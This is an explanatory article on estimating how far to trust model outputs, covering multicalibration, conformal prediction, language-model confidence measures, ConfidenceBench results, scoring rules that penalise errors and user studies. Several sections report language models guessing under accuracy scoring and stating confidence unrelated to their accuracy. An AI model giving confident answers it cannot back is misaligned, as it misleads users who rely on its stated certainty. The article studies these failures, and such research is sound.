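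*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two models can often disagree even when developers train them on the same data, because training involves chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites a result that two neural networks trained from different random starting points disagree about as often as each one errs, if an ensemble of such networks is well calibrated. Comparing many networks reveals more conflicts than comparing two. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found conflicting predictions on up to about 50% of cases among models of similar accuracy.

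A second network can help a user judge how likely a prediction is to be true. Suppose two networks for a two-class task are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases and disagree on 100. Exactly one network is right on each of those 100 cases, and because the two are equally accurate overall, each is right on 50. Both are therefore right on 850 cases and both wrong on 50. When the networks agree, they are right 850 times out of 900, or 94%. When they disagree, each is right half the time.

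### Using a disagreement to improve the models

Two equally accurate models can disagree about the probability of some outcome, such as illness. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) prove that if the disagreement is large, at least one of the models can always be improved, and they give a procedure for doing so.

1. Find the cases on which the two probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.1. If these make up less than a chosen share of all cases, such as 5%, stop.
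2. Divide them into those where the first model's probability is higher and those where the second model's is higher.
3. In each part, use labelled data that neither model was trained on to compare each model's average probability with how often the outcome occurred.
4. Pick the model and part for which (share of all cases) × (gap)² is largest, and add the gap to that model's probabilities there.
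5. Return to the first step with the corrected model.

For example, suppose the first model gives each of 200 patients, out of 1,000, a higher probability of illness than the second model does. The first model's probabilities for these patients average 0.70, and the second's average 0.40. If 90 of the 200 are ill, the true share is 0.45, so the first model's average is 0.25 too high. The procedure subtracts 0.25 from each of its probabilities for these patients, which lowers its Brier score across all 1,000 patients by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125.

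In each part, the two models' averages are more than 0.1 apart, so at least one must be more than 0.05 from the true share. Each correction lowers a Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to end, and it can end only when the models almost agree.

This doesn't contradict Marx and colleagues, who compared only linear models. A corrected model is usually no longer linear, because it contains a special rule for the disputed cases.

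The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are, but it rises steeply as the remaining disagreement shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the paper's formula gives on the order of 800,000 labelled cases to leave at most 10% of people with probabilities more than 0.1 apart. By the same rough measure, estimating the frequency in a group that makes up 5% of the population takes about 2,000 cases.

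The procedure guarantees agreement, not truth, as Roth and colleagues themselves stress. It therefore doesn't fully solve the reference class problem, although Chang and colleagues present it as a solution. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or each day's weather might be fixed in advance at 0% or 100%. Records of wet and dry days look the same either way, and two forecasters who both say 50% have no disagreement for the procedure to resolve.

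The procedure also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the last 1% on whom two models differ. They can't say which model is right about him. They suggest that because there are few such people, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

### Correcting many groups at once

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018. It uses the same kind of correction for groups, possibly overlapping, that the developer chooses in advance. The aim is for confidence to match frequency in each group, at every level of confidence.

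1. For each group and each level of confidence within it, compare the confidence with the share of outputs that were right.
2. Find a gap for which (share of all cases) × (gap)² exceeds a chosen limit.
3. Change the confidence of those outputs to the share that were right.
4. Repeat until no gap exceeds the limit.

In the table of patients above, every output has a confidence of 0.90. Suppose the limit is 0.0003. For patients over 70, the gap is 0.05 and the product is 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005, so the program lowers their confidence to 0.85. Of the patients scanned on the newer machine, 88 still have a confidence of 0.90. The network was right on 87 of them, so the program raises their confidence to 0.99. The 12 patients in both groups have a confidence of 0.85, although only 9 of their outputs were right. That gap of 0.10 gives a product of 0.012 × 0.10² = 0.00012, which is below the limit,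 so the program stops. Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least 0.0003 and the score started at 0.09, so the program could not have made more than 300 corrections.

The result depends on the order in which the program corrects the groups. If it had started with the newer machine, it would have changed the prediction for those 100 patients to 0.96. The gap for the 12 who are also over 70 would then have been 0.21, which is large enough to correct, so their prediction would have ended at 0.75. Both versions meet the same standard, but the 75-year-old gets 0.85 from one and 0.75 from the other. Roth and colleagues note that multicalibrated models are not unique for any realistic amount of data.

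Checking more groups requires only slightly more data per group, but checking small groups requires a much larger sample overall. Suppose we want to estimate the share of right outputs in each of 100 groups, with 95% certainty that every estimate is within 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires about 1,660 labelled cases per group. For 10,000 groups, it requires about 2,580 per group. If the smallest group is 1% of the population, a random sample has to contain about 166,000 cases for 100 groups and 258,000 for 10,000 groups. These figures cover one round of checking. Reusing the same cases after each correction requires more data, because the corrections start to fit chance differences.

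The list of groups can be very long. According to *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020), the original method covers any group that a small computation on the input can pick out. It does not cover a group that depends on something missing from the input, such as a symptom nobody recorded. The list also cannot include all possible groups. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that nobody could verify, with finite data, a requirement that covers every possible way of dividing up the data.

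*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* instead proposes a forecaster that randomizes its probabilities. This makes calibration possible for each individual, and in the paper's experiments it reduced calibration error on groups that the researchers had not listed in advance. But the guarantee holds on average over the random draws, so the same patient could get a different probability on a second run.

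### Split conformal prediction

A network can also give a set of answers instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. It works with any network, however badly calibrated. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has the following steps for 90% coverage with 999 labelled cases not used in training.

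1. Run the network on the 999 cases and give each a score of 1 minus the softmax probability of its true class. A high score means that the network gave the true class a low probability.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The 900th is the threshold.
3. For a new case, calculate the score that each class would have if it were the true one.
4. Output all the classes whose scores are no higher than the threshold.

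If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. The photograph in the first section had probabilities of 0.69 for chicken, 0.21 for cat and 0.10 for dog, so its set contains chicken and cat. For an image with a probability of 0.97 for chicken, the set would contain only chicken.

The guarantee assumes only that the new case and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they all come independently from the same population. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true class exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a chance of 900/1,000, or 90%. Ties can make this chance slightly higher. With *n* calibration cases, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

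The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. With a given sample of 999 cases, coverage over many new cases will usually be between 88% and 92%. If the distribution shifts, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

Coverage has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 99% of easy cases, which are four fifths of the total, and for 54% of hard ones, the same rates at which network B was right. Overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but the sets for hard cases miss the true class almost half the time.

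A set with one class may also be less than 90% likely to be right, even when 90% of all sets include the true class. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sets contain two classes, and 294 of these include the true one. The other 700 sets contain one class each, and only 606 of them (87%) need to be right for 90% coverage overall.

### Why coverage for each input is out of reach

A user would like 90% coverage for inputs exactly like their own. If the network's probabilities were correct for each input, the developer could achieve this by adding classes to the set, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities summed to at least 0.90. But the original problem was that the user didn't have correct probabilities for each input.

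A theorem shows that no useful method exists without an assumption of that kind. Suppose a method guarantees at least 90% coverage for each input in every possible population, and that inputs hardly ever repeat, as with photographs. Then for almost every input, the method's set must include each class at least 90% of the time, however implausible the class. With 1,000 classes, the sets would contain at least 900 classes on average.

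We can show why with one class, such as "dog", and a range of similar photographs so narrow that only one in a billion falls inside it. We compare the real population with an imaginary one that is identical except that every photograph in this range shows a dog. A sample of 999 calibration cases has about a one in a million chance of containing a photograph from the range, so the method almost always gets the same data from both populations. In the imaginary population, it must include "dog" for these photographs at least 90% of the time to meet its guarantee. Since the data are almost always the same, it must include "dog" for them practically as often in the real population. The argument works for every class and every such range.

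A developer can get a weaker guarantee by running the procedure separately for each group on a list, for example with one threshold for patients over 70 and another for the rest. Each group then has its own 90% coverage. The method needs at least 9 calibration cases in a group to set a threshold for 90%, but with so few, coverage varies widely from one calibration sample to another. Even with 99 cases, it usually lies between 83% and 95%.

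If the groups overlap, the developer can use the highest threshold among all the groups a patient belongs to. This keeps coverage at 90% or more in every group but makes the sets larger. Roth and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues (2022), who instead adapt multicalibration to prediction sets.

It is also possible to set a separate threshold for each true class. This guarantees, for example, that at least 90% of patients with a rare disease get a set that includes it. That helps a hospital avoid missing the disease, but a patient who doesn't yet know whether they have it can't use this guarantee to work out the chance that their own set is right.

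Coverage by group does not make a network better at hard cases. If network B has two classes, and its confidence doesn't help separate right from wrong predictions among the hard cases, it must give both classes for about 78% of them to reach 90% coverage in that group. For most hard cases, the user gets a set that rules nothing out.

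## Estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be true

The networks in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can word the same answer in many ways, and one reply may contain a dozen claims. A user therefore has to choose a claim before estimating the probability that it is true.

### What changes when the output is text

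A language model might answer the question "When did the bridge open?" with "1932", "In 1932" or "It opened in March 1932". A program that requires an exact match with the label "1932" would accept only the first answer. The third also gives the month, which may be wrong even if the year is right.

Suppose a biography makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the errors tend to occur together, it could be as high as 95%. However the errors are related, it can't be below 50%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, count a reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, but add that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. A user who will act on one claim needs to know how likely that claim is to be true, and the model's confidence may not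 help much in picking out the false ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked 100 claims from biographies and found that the models' confidence was only modestly higher for supported claims than for contradicted ones.

Developers also have to judge whether each reply is correct. They usually leave this to another language model, which can make mistakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared two automatic graders with carefully checked labels for 240 short replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a program that searched for accepted answers agreed on 83.8%. Using the program instead of the language model changed the verdict on two of the study's seven hypotheses. Graders' errors can also favour certain kinds of reply. For example, language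 models sometimes accept wrong answers that are long, even in mathematics.

### Why a benchmark score says little about a user's question

The same model can score very differently on different tests. In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 answered 74.5% of the four-option questions correctly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), it answered only 37% of SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions correctly, or 46% when told always to make its best guess. A user's question is not drawn at random from either test, so none of these figures is the probability that the model's answer to it is true. Contamination and errors in the answer key can also distort the scores.

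A language model is much more likely to be right about a fact that appears often in its training text. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in many texts, but an obscure person's birthday may appear only in one obituary. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that after pretraining, a calibrated model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once is a good estimate of how often the next thing will be new. Later training can lower the error rate, for example by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

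A model can also fail on a question that looks easy. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. A user who had seen only V3's scores on difficult exams would not have expected the mistake.

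### Token probabilities

A language model produces a probability for every token it writes, and anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write the whole reply.

1. Given the question and the text so far, the model uses softmax to assign a probability to every possible next token.
2. A program records the probability of each token that the model actually writes.
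3. The product of these probabilities is the probability of that exact wording.

Suppose a model has these probabilities when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.50 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 |

The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, but the model would name Canberra 90% of the time. This gap grows as replies get longer. A 40-token reply in which each token has a probability of 95% has an overall probability of 13%, even if every sensible alternative would have made the same claim. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but the result is not the probability of either the wording or the claim.

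Even the 0.90 is the probability that the model's answer will be Canberra, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. Pretraining minimises log loss on text, so it rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in text. If half of the relevant texts repeated a mistake, a perfectly calibrated predictor of text would give the mistake a probability of 0.5.

Even a calibrated model can write false statements most of the time. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so whichever date it writes is almost certainly wrong. A user who saw that probability would know not to rely on the date, but the sentence looks as definite as any other.

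Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each answer is a single letter. A method called P(True) also uses single letters to assess free-text answers. In a new conversation, a program shows the model the question and the answer it gave, asks whether the answer is correct, and offers two lettered options. The program then reads the probability the model assigns to the letter for "correct". Because a model may favour one letter, Moon averaged this probability over both orders of the options. Moon then recalibrated the average on labelled answers before treating it as the probability that the answer was correct.

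That correction did not carry over well between question sets. Moon fitted it on the quiz dataset TriviaQA and applied it to another, PopQA, accepting only answers with a corrected probability above 75%. This method scored worse than letting the models reply "I abstain".

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, and P(True) needs only one or two short additional runs of the model. The main obstacle is that companies often withhold the probabilities from users of their models. The probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the probability of "42" as the final answer will be close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

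### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach needs no access to the model's internal numbers.

1. Ask the same question several times in separate conversations, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers that make the same claim, which usually takes another language model.
3. Use the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence in that claim.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At most one of these dates could be right, and all three were wrong.

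Their 2026 paper tests a simple version on SimpleQA. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores are enough to work out roughly how often the answers were right:

| | Right, among all answers given | Right, among answers kept after the check | Questions still answered |
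|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 87% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 75% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 51% | 71% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 63% | 54% |

For every model, an answer was more likely to be true when two answers matched, but the size of the increase varied widely. Two matching answers from Gemini 3 Pro were much better evidence than two from Claude Opus 4.5. The check also removed some right answers, which lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy over all questions from 71% to 61%.

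The errors that remain are mostly ones the model repeats. In Meyer and colleagues' test on 100 TriviaQA questions, one model made nine errors and another made eight. Three further answers to the same question all supported the wrong answer in four of the nine cases and two of the eight. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but they show that an answer can be wrong even when all the further answers support it.

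In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model, 2,000 questions ten times each. The model was right all ten times on 48% of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36%. Asking again would rarely have produced the right answer to a question it had always got wrong. The paper's measure of "self-consistency" counts how many of the ten answers were correct. It separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but a user can't compute it without the answer key, which they don't have.

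Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and gives only a rough estimate. If eight of the ten agree, the 95% Wilson interval for how often the model would give that answer is 49% to 94%. The share of answers that agree also depends on how much randomness the developer allows. With very little, the model will give the same answer each time, whether it is right or wrong.

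### Verbalized confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which takes a single request and works with any model. The confidence it states, in words or numbers, is called verbalized confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer and explained that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. But the model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and learning to predict text doesn't require the number to match how often its answers are right.

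Results vary widely, and neither verbalized confidence nor agreement among samples is reliably better. Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of Cacioli's questions, and its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance. An estimate from its first-token probabilities reached 0.701. For the two models Meyer and colleagues tested, verbalized confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples, though these figures are uncertain because the models made so few errors. As the section on discrimination describes, Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite in small models, where agreement had twice the resolution of verbalized confidence.

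A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, using reworded prompts with the same meaning, the stated values changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For a user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence above 0.8, these changes would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

Different measures of confidence also do not always rise and fall together. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, during a conversation. In one trial, the model's wording became more probable while its verbalized confidence stayed the same or fell in 172 of 200 cases. Other models behaved differently.

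### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, the benchmark that ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, tests verbalized confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option
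- recall of a particular word from a well-known book
- questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The authors wrote the questions themselves and keep them private to keep them out of models' training data. Each model answered every question three times. If a model refused to answer, the program picked an option at random and recorded a confidence of 25%.

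The main measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% would have an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows those five and three of the best. Its last column is the score each model would have had if it had always stated its average accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
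|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly better Brier score before rounding. Opus 4.6 made more errors and matched Gemini's score only because its confidence was more informative. Its Brier score was 0.079 better than it would have been with the same confidence on every answer, an improvement about twice as large as Gemini's.

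ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also reflects accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25 and falls short of the random baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 falls short of it too, although its confidence was more useful than a constant. The clearest failure is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose confidence was far worse than a constant. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.344, compared with 0.067 for GPT-5 Standard, the lowest of any model.

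With 200 questions, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 82.7% is about 77% to 88%, and repeating the same questions three times doesn't narrow it much. Small differences between models could therefore come from the choice of questions. The human Brier score of 0.105 comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

In a narrower test that includes some later models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess the ages of authors and state their confidence. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 over 324 answers. DeepSeek V4 stated about 88% confidence nearly every time. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the two best scores on ConfidenceBench, so a good result on one kind of question doesn't mean that a model's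 confidence will be useful on another.

### How accuracy scores reward guessing

A model can avoid stating a falsehood by answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose among models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

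Two OpenAI models show what this means for a user. These are their results on SimpleQA, from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |

When GPT-5-mini answers one of these questions, its answer is twice as likely to be true as an answer from o4-mini, even though o4-mini has the higher accuracy.

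The arithmetic behind the incentive to guess is correct. It is less clear how much of models' guessing the incentive explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers also don't always follow the incentive. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy.

### Scores that penalise errors

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

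*q* − *L*(1 − *q*),

which is above zero only when *q* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 version.) On SimpleQA, this penalty would give GPT-5-mini −0.46 points per question and o4-mini −2.10, which reverses their ranking.

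Kalai and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA's questions with the scoring rule included. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The check for two consistent answers improved their scores at every penalty, although it had lowered them under ordinary accuracy scoring.

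Moon objects that more abstention doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold. In tests of 12 versions of small open models, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% left the rate almost unchanged. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which a model applying the threshold to a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would not do. A benchmark that reported only abstention rates would not have shown this inconsistency. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so the result may not apply to them.

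Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely name a threshold when they ask a question, and that the harm an error does depends on what users will do with the answer. They add that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

Some evaluations now penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score to penalise confident errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models, reports calibration error, but its main score is still accuracy. Developers can also reward models during training for admitting uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When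 Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### What training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that, on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters were well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues point out that pretraining minimises log loss, which favours calibration, while post-training may optimise for other goals.

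More recent work has looked for signs of correctness inside the network. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fitted a probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to predict how often the model would get each question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual frequency, without anyone asking the model how confident it was.

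They fitted a second probe to predict verbalized confidence and compared its weights with those of the first. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. Here it was below 0.04, so the two probes used the model's internal values in almost unrelated ways. This is limited evidence that the model represents accuracy and verbalized confidence separately, because two random directions among thousands of internal values are usually almost orthogonal too. But it fits the finding that these models often state a confidence unrelated to their accuracy.

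The way Miao and Ungar asked the model for its confidence also mattered. They compared two directions in the model's internal values, one separating high from low stated confidence and the other separating high from low accuracy. The similarity between these directions reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it did both in one reply. The researchers therefore read the accuracy signal in one run and adjusted the stated confidence to match it in another, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A user would need access to the model's internal values to do this.

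Training can also bring verbalized confidence closer to the internal signal. A probe on Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's verbalized confidence. Cacioli trained the model on 2,000 questions to state a confidence based on how many of its ten earlier answers to each question had been right. On new questions from the same source, the AUROC of its verbalized confidence rose to 0.774. The model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5%, and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli's preregistered plan had failed because it trained only on questions the model usually got right, which gave it hardly any examples of low confidence.

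A similar problem affects models trained to reason at length. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three such models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies. When they trained one of the models with a reward based on the Brier score, its ECE fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and this model rarely produced a low confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Training the model on examples spread evenly over all levels of confidence before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination.

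In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics outside the training data. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, since the researchers used the models' stated confidence before training and a probe afterwards.

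Across all ten models, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the trained confidence followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. On arithmetic problems similar to the training ones, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On new medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency.

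Consistency is a reasonable guide when a model is usually right. But when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option, its consistency is high and its accuracy is close to zero. The trained confidence was also far too high on many such questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that these errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because a firmly learned falsehood can produce the same internal signal as a fact. They tested fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason may do better.

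### Checking confidence against known answers

To turn any of these signals into a probability, someone has to compare it with the truth on similar questions. Suppose a law firm collects 200 questions like those its staff ask, has the model answer each one five times, and has a lawyer check the most common answer:

| | Questions | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers agree | 120 | 108 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
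| Some disagree | 80 | 40 | 50% | 39% to 61% |

The model's overall accuracy of 74% is too low for questions where the five answers agree and too high for the rest. For a new question of the same kind, the firm can estimate a 90% chance that the answer is true if all five agree and 50% if they don't. The 12 unanimous errors are probably the hardest for staff to notice, and asking the model a sixth time is unlikely to expose them. Someone has to check the answers against a source that doesn't depend on the model.

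## Tell the user how far to rely on an output

The law firm's figures from the previous section help its staff only if someone tells them whether the model's five answers agreed, and they act on that information. Studies of how people respond to such information have had mixed results.

### Five ways to present the same model

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors should see how an AI system performed on earlier cases like the current one. Their evidence is an experiment with 272 members of the public, not doctors, first reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Participants read details about a person, such as age, education and type of work, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They each practised on 10 cases, then judged 40 more for a bonus, and learned after every case whether they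 were right.

One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right on 80% of the cases, with different information about its reliability. To calculate its accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to find groups in which the model was often right or often wrong. They then showed the share of right predictions in the group that the person belonged to. These were the average scores:

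| What participants saw | Right judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Gurney and colleagues conclude that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions at all. That is slightly too strong, because the 95% interval for the gain over working alone runs from about −1.7 to +4.9 percentage points. The group shown accuracy on similar people did 2.5 points better than the group shown only the prediction, but that difference could be due to chance in groups of about 55. The people who worked alone took part in a separate batch, so the researchers did not assign them at random.

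The model was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these 8 so that the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. When the figures were low, the odds that participants followed the wrong prediction were about 40% lower than in the group that saw only the prediction. When the figures were high, the odds were 2.8 times those of the prediction-only group for people who saw the confidence, and 1.9 times for people who saw the accuracy on similar people. Gurney and colleagues describe accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 results support this only when it is compared with showing confidence, and even that difference was not significant.

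### Earlier experiments on accuracy and confidence

Telling people a model's accuracy affects how often they follow it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some were told the model's accuracy was 60% or 70%, some were told 90% or 95%, and some were told nothing. People followed the model more often when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases they had judged so far. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they learned this, and about 1% afterwards.

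Helping users understand an accuracy figure doesn't seem to be enough. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar comparisons to explain a 75% accuracy to people judging loan applications. In two studies, with 281 and 248 participants, the comparisons did not help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants overestimated their own ability.

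Results conflict on whether showing people a model's confidence makes their judgements more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave people income predictions with messages such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The confidence was well calibrated, and people adopted the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Yet their final judgements were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were hard for people too, so someone who rejected an uncertain prediction had no better answer to replace it with. The experiment also had only 72 participants, so it could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the 2025 study.

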